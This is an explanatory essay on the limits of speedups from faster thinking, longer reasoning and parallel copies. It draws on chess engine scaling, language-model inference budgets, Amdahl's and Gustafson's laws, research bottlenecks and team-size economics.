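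Humans can also be the cheaper choice for difficult research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that human contributors needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It gave several AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve a highly optimised entry. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while GPT-5 made no real progress. METR calculated that the agents were better value than people only up to a budget limit, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. The study did not include Fable 5, Opus 5 or anything newer, so the limit may have risen since.

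## How much skill does extra thinking time buy?

Chess players and chess programs play better when they have longer to think, but each doubling of thinking time tends to add less as they approach perfect play. Running a weak program a thousand times faster can make it almost impossible for the original to beat, while a program that already plays nearly perfectly gains little. Longer reasoning also helps language models far more on some tasks than on others.

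Chess is a good test case because we can set the thinking time exactly and measure skill separately. Players also need nothing from the outside world during a game, so doubling a program's speed has the same effect as doubling the time on its clock.

### The Elo scale

Chess players have Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which the gap between two players predicts their average score. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

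expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A rating gap of 70 points gives an expected score of 0.60, a gap of 200 gives 0.76 and a gap of 400 gives 0.91. In *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds* (2025), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan places a bright beginner at 1000, a good club player at 1600, a master at 2200 and a contender for the world championship at 2800. The best chess programs, or engines, are rated above 3500.

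### What a doubling is worth to an engine

In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) found that the rating a chess engine gains from doubling its thinking time depends heavily on how much time it already has. Engine enthusiasts had long assumed a gain of about 70 points per doubling, which Hippke called "forum wisdom". He measured thinking by the number of positions the engine Stockfish 8 examined per move. He started at 17.5 million positions, where Stockfish 8 had a rating of 3302, and matched it against a copy with half the time. He repeated the halving until the engine examined 4,300 positions per move and its rating had fallen to 1903.

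In his results, starting from the smallest budget, the first 16-fold increase in thinking added 899 points, the next 403 and the last 97, or an average of 225, 101 and 24 points per doubling. Gains from a single doubling ranged from 335 points at the smallest budget to 14 at the largest. These single-doubling figures are unreliable because some matches had only 100 games. Two neighbouring doublings, for example, added 53 and 175 points. The pattern also varies by engine, with the gain per doubling falling below 70 points at about one million positions per move for Stockfish 8 and about four million for Houdini 3.

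The computer chess site rebel13.nl ran a larger experiment in October 2021. It played the two strongest engines of the time, Stockfish 14 and Komodo Dragon 2.5, each against itself over thousands of games, with an average of one, two, four, eight or sixteen seconds per move. It also tested nine weaker engines, three of which appear in the table.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
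|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +37 | +35 | +15 | +27 |
| Komodo Dragon 2.5 | 3650 | +55 | +47 | +44 | +34 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 |
| Clover 2.4 | 3200 | +112 | +98 | +87 | +64 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 |

Fruit gained more than 110 points from every doubling of thinking time, and the gain hardly shrank from one doubling to the next, so longer thinking doesn't always bring diminishing returns. The decline is clearest in the engines that were already very strong.

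### Why the gains shrink

Once an engine has found the best move, more time cannot improve its choice. Two very strong players also tend to draw, which limits how far apart their ratings can be. When Dragon played itself with eight seconds for one side and sixteen for the other, 91.9% of the games were draws. The side with more time scored 53.4%, so it won about 7.5% of the games and lost less than 1%. It won more than ten times as often as it lost, but its score corresponds to a gap of only 24 rating points. Even if it had won every game that wasn't a draw, the gap would have been 28.

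Matches between versions of the same engine can also exaggerate an improvement. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, another of Hippke's posts, compares Stockfish 3 with Stockfish 13. Stockfish 13 led by 631 points in the developers' own tests between versions, but by 379 on a rating list that included many other engines. That gain came from better software, but extra time may also help less against unfamiliar opponents than in self-play.

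We can't avoid these problems by looking up an engine's rating at different speeds. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, reported that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on a list for blitz (very fast chess) and 3600 on one for slower games, although the engine doesn't play worse with more time. Kominek explained that the two lists rate separate pools of players, and that differences between engines show up more in fast games.

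In a forum post titled *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass (2026) wrote that top engines now gain "almost 0 elo points" from a doubling of speed. The post has no measurements, but the claim fits the trend in the earlier experiments. One reply pointed out that if a doubling added no strength at all, we could keep halving an engine's time without weakening it. The claim can therefore only be true of engines that already have plenty of time.

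Blass also imagined a game so complex that working out who is winning takes 24 hours. In that game, a player with two hours would do no better than a player with one. Extra time can therefore help little when a problem is far out of reach, as well as when the player has almost solved it.

### A thousandfold speed-up

A thousandfold speed-up is about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024). At 70 rating points each, they would add 700 points, and the faster player would score 0.98 against its slower self. The measured rates give very different results depending on where the engine starts.

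| Starting point | Points from ten doublings | Expected score against its former self |
|---|---|---|
| Any engine, by the old rule of 70 points | 700 | 0.98 |
| Stockfish 8 at 17,000 positions per move (measured) | 863 | 0.99 |
| Dragon at one second per move, if its gains keep shrinking at the same rate | about 300 | 0.85 |
| Stockfish 8 at 17.5 million positions per move, if every doubling still adds 14 points | 140 | 0.69 |

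The last two rows are extrapolations, and the final one probably overstates the gain because it assumes that the gains stop shrinking. So we can't infer much about an engine's skill from a thousandfold speedup unless we also know how well it played before.

### How much people gain from more time

People also play worse when they have less time. Regan estimates how well people play by comparing their moves with an engine's evaluations and converting the result into a rating. For 60 moves, standard tournament chess typically allows 150 minutes, rapid chess 25 and blitz 5. He found that play was 240 points weaker in rapid than in standard chess, and 575 points weaker in blitz, with a margin of about 25 points either way. Each doubling of thinking time therefore adds about 144 points between blitz and rapid, and about 93 between rapid and standard. These gains are closer to those of the weaker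 engines than to those of the strongest ones.

Some online tournaments let players give up half their time before a game. Lichess' *Fair time handicaps* analysed tens of thousands of games in which only the higher-rated player did this. These players performed 155 points below their rating in five-minute games, 168 points below in three-minute games and 293 points below in one-minute games, where the time it takes to move the pieces probably explains part of the loss. The loss may also be smaller than these figures suggest. In another analysis on Lichess, most groups of players who halved their time won about 40% of games against opponents with similar ratings, which implies a loss of at most 70 points.

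Chess players' slowest moves can be worse than their fastest, probably because people think longest about the hardest positions. Among players rated 2000 to 2200, Regan found that moves made within ten seconds matched the quality of a 3235-rated player, while moves that took five to ten minutes matched that of a 1460-rated player. In *Time and Difficulty*, Regan (2024) reported that players took an average of 40 seconds when one move clearly stood out and 252 seconds when many moves had similar value. When players had three minutes or less left on the clock, the quality of their moves fell to a rating of about 1540.

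To study how people choose when to think, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, compared the move an engine chose after a minimal search with the one it chose after a deep search, for each position in more than 12 million games. They used the difference in winning chances between the two moves as their measure of the benefit of thinking. In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when this benefit was 40 percentage points than when it was zero. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely. These results suggest one reason for diminishing returns. If players already spend their time where it helps most, any extra time goes to positions where it helps less. The study doesn't measure how many rating points extra time is worth.

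In correspondence chess, players can take days over a move, but the main international federation allows them to use engines. We can therefore learn little from modern results about what unaided people can do with far more time.

### Could a club player with a year per move match a grandmaster?

A good club player rated 1600 would have to gain 900 points to reach 2500, the rating required for the grandmaster title. A standard game allows about 2.5 minutes per move. A year of thinking per move is 210,000 times as long, or nearly 18 doublings, so each doubling would have to add about 51 points.

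Regan's figures imply a gain of 93 points per doubling of thinking time in slow games. At that rate, the player would gain more than 1,600 points and overtake every human. But the rate had already fallen from 144 to 93 as the games got longer. If it kept falling at the same pace, the total gain would level off at about 400 points, leaving the player at around 2000. We can't tell which extrapolation is right, because nobody has tested unaided players over anything like this range.

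A chess player with extra time still has to choose which lines to examine and judge the positions they lead to, because there are too many lines to check them all. The mathematician Claude Shannon calculated that a machine checking one variation per microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, according to IFLScience. A player who judges positions poorly might just make the same mistakes more slowly.

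A better method would change the answer. In Hippke's experiment, Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2716 when it examined about 34,000 positions per move. If the club player followed Stockfish's program with pencil and paper and took ten minutes over each position, one move would take about eight months. Engine ratings don't correspond exactly to human ones, but the moves would probably be of grandmaster quality. However, the skill would come from the program, since the player would only be carrying out its instructions.

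A player without a ready-made method would have to develop one, which is plausible because a 60-move game would give them 60 years to practice and analyze. A club player who learned during those years could well reach grandmaster strength, but someone who kept thinking in the same way might not.

### Language models that reason for longer

A faster language model can write more reasoning in the same wall-clock time, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. We can measure how much this extra reasoning helps by giving a model a larger token budget and seeing how much its score rises.

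*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger inference budgets than usual. The table shows their average gain, in percentage points, from raising the budget beyond the largest that testers typically use.

| Test | Subject | Increase in tokens | Gain in score | Gain per doubling |
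|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many fields | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line computer tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

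On HealthBench, 625 times as many tokens added a third of a point. The two increases of nearly 12 points are averages, with large differences between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. Newer models generally made better use of large token budgets, so current models may gain more than the models tested.

The usual budgets for software tasks are already large, so the small gains from raising them don't mean that reasoning is useless there. *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of this and related work, reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance on the software tests by about 25%.

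Some of these gains also came from help that a model wouldn't always have. McFadyen and colleagues let the models submit many answers and gave credit if any was right. In half the runs, the models also learned whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Extra reasoning helps more when the model has a checker, meaning a quick and reliable test of whether a proposed answer is right.

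The gains look larger if we measure a model's time horizon instead of its score. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the best models' horizon, at an 80% success rate, from roughly two hours to 14 hours. On average, each doubling of the budget lengthened the horizon by about 57%. One simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

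A person may still make better use of a very long period than a model does. In a note on measuring AI agents, METR draws their performance levelling off sooner than human performance when spending rises, and considers this realistic for most tasks today. The NanoGPT speedrun fits this pattern, since agents were better value than people only up to a limited budget. The argument from sped-up humans assumes that the system would keep pace with a person over the whole k years. This pattern weakens it, because a model that matches an expert over a day of work might not do so over a year.

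### Training against thinking time

Developers can also improve a model by training it for longer. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace thinking in Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He trained about 200 models and varied the number of positions they searched before each move, from 1 to 512. For the largest board, with nine cells on each side, his results fitted the formula

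log₁₀(thinking) = −1.2 × log₁₀(training) + 0.004 × Elo + 29,

where thinking and training are amounts of computation. If the rating stays the same, ten times as much training reduces the thinking required by a factor of about 15. If training stays the same, ten times as much thinking adds 250 points. That is 75 points per doubling, close to the old rule in chess.

By this formula, a thousand times as much thinking is worth about 300 times as much training. But Jones also found that, for any one trained model, the rating follows an S-shaped curve as search increases, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. Extra thinking can replace extra training only until the rating levels off.

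In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Toby Ord gave a similar exchange rate for language models. He estimated that longer reasoning can replace a tenfold increase in initial training, but makes each use of the model about ten times as expensive. He compared training to a person's schooling, and reasoning to the time they spend on a particular job. A company pays for training once but for reasoning every time the model is used. Ord said the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power. At his exchange rate, a thousandfold increase in thinking would be worth one and a half such steps, if the model could make good use of it.

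Whether extra thinking time can make up for lower ability depends on the task. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey, cites evidence that smaller models can beat larger ones on difficult reasoning problems if they use their thinking time well, but notes that such gains are not guaranteed. Better software can also replace thinking time. In Hippke's comparison of Stockfish versions, the 2013 version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the 2021 version.

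### How far chess generalises

The shrinking gains that the best chess engines get from extra thinking time are a poor guide to problems that nobody is close to solving. No engine can do better than perfect play, and the top engines seem to be near that limit. In science or engineering, we often don't know where the limit is. A fast thinker might improve steadily for a long time, as the chess engine Fruit did, or might get nowhere because the problem is still too hard.

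Chess engines can also work out the consequences of a move from the rules alone. Programmers and mathematicians can often check their ideas in a similar way, and AISI found that the gains from extra computing seem strongest in such fields. It expects weaker gains where feedback is missing, slow or unreliable. A thousand times as much thinking might add very little there, as it did in the medical conversations.

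Elo ratings also measure only the quality of each decision, but a faster worker can make more decisions too. A mathematician who thinks a thousand times faster could spend all the extra time on one problem, or spend the usual time on each of a thousand problems. The chess results apply to the first choice, where returns usually diminish. With the second choice, output could rise a thousandfold without any improvement in skill, if the problems are separate and of similar difficulty.

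## How much do serial steps and waiting limit the gain?

If a tenth of a project's time goes to waiting for the outside world, faster thinking can make the project at most ten times faster. Extra workers may help even less, because they can't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. These limits assume the project's steps stay the same. Researchers can sometimes get around the limits by running experiments in parallel, choosing better experiments or taking on a bigger project.

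### Amdahl's law

Suppose that a job takes one hour and that we speed up a share p of it by a factor s. That part now takes p/s hours and the rest still takes 1 − p hours, so

speedup = 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

If we make 90% of the job a hundred times faster, the whole job gets about 9.2 times faster (1/(0.1 + 0.009)). Even an infinite speedup of that 90% would only raise this to 10, because the remaining tenth still takes as long as before. If we can speed up 99% of the job a hundredfold, the whole job gets about 50 times faster, and the limit is 100.

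Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, although Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations. He doubted that connecting many processors was the best way to build faster computers. About 40% of the instructions computers ran were "housekeeping", the work of managing data, which apparently had to run in sequence. He thought a specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. Many processors could then do at most five to seven times as much as one. He concluded that effort put into parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

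The same arithmetic applies to AI agents. In the office tasks described earlier, Claude Fable 5 spent about 25.5 of its 28.5 minutes writing and the other three waiting for its tools. If it wrote ten times as fast, it would finish in about 5.6 minutes, a gain of 5.1 times. If the wait stayed at three minutes, the gain could not exceed 9.5 times at any writing speed.

### Waiting, serial thought and divisible thought

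Critics of the idea of fast AI often treat everything that resists speeding up as a single obstacle. It is more useful to divide the time one person would need for a project into three parts:

- W is time spent waiting on the world, for example while cells grow.
- S is thinking that has to go in order.
- P is thinking that several workers could share.

A speed factor of k shortens all the thinking, while N copies shorten only the part they can share. The project therefore takes

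time = W + S/k + P/(kN).

Suppose a project would take one worker at human speed 100 days, with 10 days of waiting, 30 of serial thought and 60 of divisible thought. At ten times human speed, one worker would finish in 10 + 3 + 6 = 19 days. A thousand copies at human speed would need 10 + 30 + 0.06 days, or about 40. A thousand copies at ten times human speed would need about 13. The table compares these gains with those for a second imaginary project, which has no waiting, one day of serial thought and 99 days of divisible thought.

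| Workers | Gain with W = 10, S = 30, P = 60 | Gain with W = 0, S = 1, P = 99 |
|---|---|---|
| One, at 10 times human speed | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000, at human speed | 2.5 times | 91 times |
| 1,000, at 10 times human speed | 7.7 times | 910 times |

In the first project, only waiting limits the gain from faster thinking, so the project can never go more than ten times faster. Waiting and serial thought together limit the gain from extra copies to 2.5 times, and the thousand copies already nearly reach that limit. In the second project, extra copies help far more than a tenfold speedup does, because nearly all the work can be divided.

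After a large speedup, reducing waiting can save more time than increasing speed further. With a thousand copies working at ten times human speed, the first project takes 13 days, 10 of which are spent waiting. Doubling the speed again would bring the total down to 11.5 days, while halving the waiting would bring it down to 8.

The formula overstates the gain for large groups, because it assumes that copies can divide P perfectly and lose no time to coordination. But it slightly overstates how much waiting limits the gain, since workers can often think about something else in the meantime.

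We can't easily tell how large S is in real research, but it is clearly large for some problems. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many squares independently, while in a hard one the squares depend on one another. Extra people can therefore speed up a pile of easy puzzles but not a single hard one, even if both take the same total work.

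Liu and colleagues formally define a problem as parallel if a manageable number of processors can solve it in very few steps. For an input of size n, the number of processors may grow as a power of n, but the number of steps only as a power of log n. With a million items, (log₂ n)² is only about 400. They call all other problems inherently serial and assume, as most theorists do, that a single processor can still solve some of them quickly. The definition concerns a problem's hardest cases, so many practical cases may be easier to divide. An approximate answer found in parallel may also be good enough.

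### What do fast thinkers wait for?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the best-known case for the importance of waiting in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism". He wrote that no amount of thought will reveal how cells age, because that takes experiments on living things, which last days, months or years. He also argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider. He thought "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared, though he expected AI to speed up science.

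Kelly was right that waiting sets a limit, but his argument doesn't tell us how low the limit is. That depends on how much of the work is waiting. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) makes an estimate with a formula much like the one above, except that it doesn't separate serial from divisible thought. Its example is a three-year project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of laboratory work, including three months of biological processes that nobody can speed up.

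If AI makes only the mental work a hundred times faster, the project takes 12.2 months, a threefold gain. If robots also make the rest of the laboratory work 25 times faster, it takes 3.6 months, a tenfold gain. Waiting for cells or animals takes up 83% of that time, so the gain would be only twelvefold even if all the other work took no time. The factors of 100 and 25 come from the upper range of published results, many of them for single tasks under good conditions. Of eight senior biomedical researchers the team consulted, seven thought 25 was too high for carrying out experiments.

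The tenfold gain also depends on other people speeding up, because Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and publication as mental work. Average approval times range from 50 to 138 days, and papers take an average of 199 days to go from preprint to journal. If the project still had to wait 50 days for approval and 199 for publication, it would take almost a year, and the gain would fall to about threefold.

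Some of this waiting could be shortened. In one study that Hebenstreit and colleagues cite, peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours on a paper in each round. Most of the delay is time in a queue, which journals could reduce, and researchers can build on a preprint before a journal accepts it. By contrast, a trial that measures a drug's effect after three months can't finish sooner, however quickly people work.

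Clinical trials can take years. Making better computer chips also involves physical work that Genewein and colleagues say nobody can speed up without limit. They add that even purely digital researchers have to wait for their experiments to finish. In AI research, these experiments include the training runs that produce new models. Researchers can shorten those runs if they have more computing power, as a later section discusses.

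Software built for people creates smaller delays that add up. A person barely notices when a program takes two seconds to respond, but for a system that thinks 1,000 times as fast (k = 1,000), the wait is like 33 minutes. Programmers can often remove these delays by giving the system direct access to the data.

### The novelty bottleneck

An AI system may also have to wait for the people who direct it. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models how their effort grows with the size of a task. The task consists of E decisions, and a share ν of them are novel, which means that the AI can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions. People also have to check the output, correct errors and break the task into parts. If each of these jobs takes an amount of effort proportional to E, the total human effort is

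H = (ν + v + r + d)E,

where v, r and d are the average effort per decision spent on checking, repairing and dividing.

Under this formula, doubling the size of a task always doubles the human effort. A better AI reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task. In Liang's simulations of tasks where 30% of decisions were novel, a stronger agent cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a novel decision. The simulations illustrate how the model behaves but don't test whether it is true.

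If people have to do a tenth of the work at human speed, Amdahl's law limits the whole project to a tenfold gain. Liang uses this limit to explain a forecast about a century of progress in biology, which a later section examines. The model has five assumptions, and Liang describes what would happen if each one failed. The last column applies these assumptions to an autonomous system, which sets its own intermediate goals and works without human direction.

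| Assumption | What happens if it fails | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs its own specification | One general instruction can settle many decisions, so effort grows somewhat more slowly than the task | May hold |
| Every decision is either novel or routine, and the novel share is constant | The AI guesses some novel decisions correctly, but effort still grows in proportion | May hold |
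| People have to inspect the output | Automatic tests or proof checkers take over much of the checking | Fails if the system can check its own work |
| People supply the goals and know what they want | If people discover their goals along the way, they have to stay involved; if the AI pursues its own goals, the model no longer applies | Fails |
| The AI does not learn during the task | The novel share shrinks, and the effort of specifying may grow only with the logarithm of E | Depends on the system |

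Novel decisions may still be hard for an autonomous system, but they take the machine's time instead of a person's. In the toy formula they become part of S or P, and a higher speed factor shortens both. Liang accepts this and estimates that a system thinking a hundred times faster than a human researcher could fit a year of successive insights into a few days.

Liang also argues that extra copies wouldn't help with such work because insights have to come one after another. The model doesn't establish this, because it treats decisions as roughly independent, and different workers can make independent decisions at the same time. Liang's own formula for teams allows for this, since wall-clock time grows only with the square root of E, while total human effort grows in proportion to E. Some discoveries surely depend on earlier ones, but we would need evidence from real research to know how long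 these chains of dependent discoveries are.

Liang expected AI to exploit existing knowledge very effectively but remain mediocre at frontier research. Liang named mathematics as a field where AI might escape the bottleneck, because a proof-checking program can verify results without people having to inspect them. AI has since done better than mediocre in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list several AI results, including a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-standing open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be.

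### Ways around the limits

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division between serial and parallel work, as *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) points out. In practice, people with more workers or better tools often change the work.

**Taking on a bigger problem.** In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, Gustafson (1988) described three engineering simulations at Sandia National Laboratories that ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one. He gave their serial share as 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula predicts speedups of only about 110 to 200. According to *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), major newspapers suggested that the team had disproved a basic law of computing.

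It hadn't, because the team had made the problems bigger along with the machine. Suppose that serial work takes up a share s′ of the running time on N processors. A single processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N times as long to do the same enlarged job, so

scaled speedup = N − (N − 1)s′.

With N = 1,024 and s′ = 0.8%, this gives a speedup of 1,016. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains that Gustafson's percentage is the serial share of the running time on many processors, while Amdahl's is the serial share on one. On one processor, the same serial work would take up only about 0.0008% of the enlarged job's running time. Amdahl's formula also gives 1,016 with that figure.

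The value of copies depends heavily on whether the goal is to finish a job sooner or to do a bigger one. In the first imaginary project, a thousand copies at human speed finish only 2.5 times sooner. But if they keep to the original 100 days, they can use the 60 days of divisible time to do 60,000 days of work, and so get about 600 times as much done. That helps if the task is to search a large library of possible drugs and there are enough laboratories, but it won't deliver a particular drug any sooner if that drug needs ten experiments in sequence.

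**Simulating instead of experimenting.** A simulation can replace waiting with computation. Hebenstreit and colleagues left this possibility out of their estimates, so their ceiling of twelve could be too low. However, Genewein and colleagues say that the weather, living organisms, economies and societies may be too complex to simulate precisely enough. Kelly also objected that someone still has to test a simulation against the real system, at the real system's pace.

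Simulations can also be serial. Liu and colleagues point out that colliding billiard balls can in principle carry out any computation, so no general shortcut can predict where they will end up, and the computer has to work through the collisions in order. Moving a step from the laboratory to a simulation may therefore turn W into S.

Suppose that in the first imaginary project we replace eight of the ten days of waiting with a simulation that takes eight days of serial computation, and that faster hardware speeds up the simulation as much as the thinking. A thousand copies at human speed still finish only 2.5 times sooner, because the simulation takes them as long as the waiting did. For a thousand copies at ten times human speed, the change raises the gain from 7.7 to about 17 times.

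Theoretical fields often don't need physical experiments. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that these fields may speed up first, and that others will follow only as they find faster ways to test hypotheses.

In a reply to Kelly, *Think Twice* (2013) lists four ways to speed up experimentation: run experiments faster, run them more efficiently, run them in parallel, and choose more useful ones. It speculates that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one would from a thousand.

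To see how such a saving is possible, suppose a chemist has 1,024 temperatures to choose from and wants to find the lowest at which a reaction works. The reaction also works at every higher temperature, and each test takes a month.

- If the chemist starts at the bottom and tests each temperature in turn, the search takes about 43 years on average.
- If each test is halfway up the range that remains, the search takes ten months.
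- If the chemist runs 31 tests at once, spaced evenly across the range, and then 31 more within the gap that contains the answer, the search takes two months.

Better choices save more here than any realistic number of extra tests. But even a perfect reasoner who runs one test at a time needs ten, because singling out one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes ten bits. Running tests side by side cuts the number of rounds but takes 62 tests instead of ten. With 1,023 tests at once, the chemist would need only one round, but that round would still take a month.

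Real laboratories have already made gains of this kind. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, handling 16 samples in parallel. Doing those experiments by hand, at half a day each, would have taken nearly a year. The time savings came mainly from running samples together and never stopping, so a chemist who needed the result of one experiment before planning the next would gain much less.

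Sometimes people can shorten the wait itself. One materials laboratory reportedly cut sintering (fusing a powder with heat) from between two and six hours to ten minutes. A protein engineering project took six months, including shipping delays. Its researchers estimated that better planning could bring this down to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. If they are right, logistics, not biology, took up most of those six months.

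## How much more do larger groups of people get done?

Larger groups of people usually get more done in total but less per person. Members spend time training and informing one another, and some repeat others' work. Economists summarise the loss with the parallel exponent, λ, but their estimates range from about 0.2 to above 2. If λ is 0.2, a million researchers achieve about sixteen times as much as one researcher, and if λ is 1, they achieve a million times as much.

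### Brooks's law

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". According to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*, Brooks called this an "outrageous oversimplification". Adding people can delay a project mainly because they have to learn it before they are useful, and the people who already know it have to stop and teach them.

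Suppose that ten programmers have two months of work left, or 20 person-months. Their manager adds five people who need two months of training, which takes up half the time of five experienced colleagues. The team then does 7.5 person-months of work in each of the first two months. The remaining five person-months take all 15 people another ten days, so the project finishes ten days later than it would have without them. If ten months of work had been left, adding the same five people would have finished the project more than two months sooner.

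Larger teams also have more communication to manage. A team of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 pairs for 10 people and 4,950 for 100. The Jargon File's *Brooks's Law*, an entry in a glossary of programmers' slang, explains the law by this difference in growth. The benefit of dividing the work is proportional to the number of programmers, while the cost of coordinating them is proportional to its square. If each person does one unit of work and each pair uses up 1% of a unit, the team's output is

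n − 0.01 × n(n − 1)/2.

This peaks at about 50 units with 100 people and falls to zero with 201.

Real organisations can grow far beyond 201 people because most of their members never need to talk to one another. Northeastern University's *Combinatorial Explosion of Communication Channels*, a page of course notes, recommends dividing a project into subprojects whose managers handle most of the communication between them. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and only the team leaders talk across teams, the number of pairs falls from 4,950 to 495. If a million people organise the same way, with leaders of leaders up to a single top group of ten, they need about 5 million pairs instead of 500 billion. At about five pairs per person, the number of pairs grows only in proportion to the workforce.

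A drawback of a hierarchy is that a message may have to pass through ten intermediaries. A hierarchy also works well only if the project divides into parts that rarely affect one another. Software designers try to arrange this by making programs modular. They decide in advance how the modules will exchange data, so that one team can rewrite its module without consulting the others.

### Stepping on toes

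Researchers can waste effort even when communication is easy. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but two teams that invent the same algorithm achieve little more than one team would. Economists call this effect "stepping on toes".

The parallel exponent, λ, measures how much work a group loses because its members get in one another's way. N workers do as much as N^λ workers would without this loss. If λ = 1, nothing is lost, and if λ = 0.5, four times as many people get twice as much done.

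| λ | Gain from doubling the workforce | Gain from 1,000 workers | Gain from a million workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.3 times | 16 times | 250 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 178 times | 32,000 times |
| 1 | 2 times | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

One value of λ probably can't describe groups of every size. At λ = 0.4, a thousand average engineers would get no more done than one average engineer working sixteen times as fast, which is hard to believe of a large software company. But the same value implies that expanding from 100 engineers to 1,000 is like making the original 100 work 2.5 times as fast, which is quite plausible. The exponent may be close to 1 in small groups and lower in large ones. If so, we can't apply an estimate from a large industry to the whole range from one worker to a million.

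The rule may also fail for very large groups, because N^λ keeps rising however many workers there are. Trammell considers this implausible because serial steps limit what extra workers can add. For example, no number of engineers using today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. Better tools can raise the limit, but Trammell writes that how fast they do so "has barely been studied".

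### Estimates of the parallel exponent

The exponent comes from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version used by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*,

(1/A) dA/dt = θA^(−β)I^λ.

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of technology. I is the amount of research effort and θ is a constant. λ describes how much faster a larger workforce makes progress at a given moment, and β describes how much harder progress becomes as technology advances.

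Historical data rarely allow economists to separate λ from β. If technology and research effort both grow at steady rates, the right side of the equation has to stay constant, and so

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of I.

Between 1948 and 2014, US productivity (the output the economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital) grew by 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15%. The ratio λ/β is therefore about 0.27. A λ of 1 with a β of 3.65 gives this ratio, but so does a λ of 0.4 with a β of 1.46, and we can't tell from steady past growth which pair is right. AI could suddenly increase the number of researchers a thousandfold. Progress would then at first be 1,000 times as fast with the first pair and 16 times as fast with the second.

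Erdil and colleagues used the irregularities in the data to estimate λ separately. They also looked at the chess engine Stockfish and four areas of software research.

| Field | Measure of research effort | Best estimate of λ | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Researchers | 1.33 | Standard error 0.82 |
| Stockfish | Tests per day | 0.39 | Standard error 0.08 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.41 | 0.29 to 6.0 |
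| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Authors of papers | 1.48 | 0.27 to 6.7 |
| Linear programming (optimising within limits) | Authors of papers | 1.26 | 0.22 to 5.8 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | Authors of papers | 2.14 | 0.39 to 11.3 |

In the US data, productivity and research effort rose so closely together that 67 years of figures held about as much information as three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that extra researchers don't speed up progress at all. They concluded that anyone who believes that more researchers drove US growth must have reasons other than these data.

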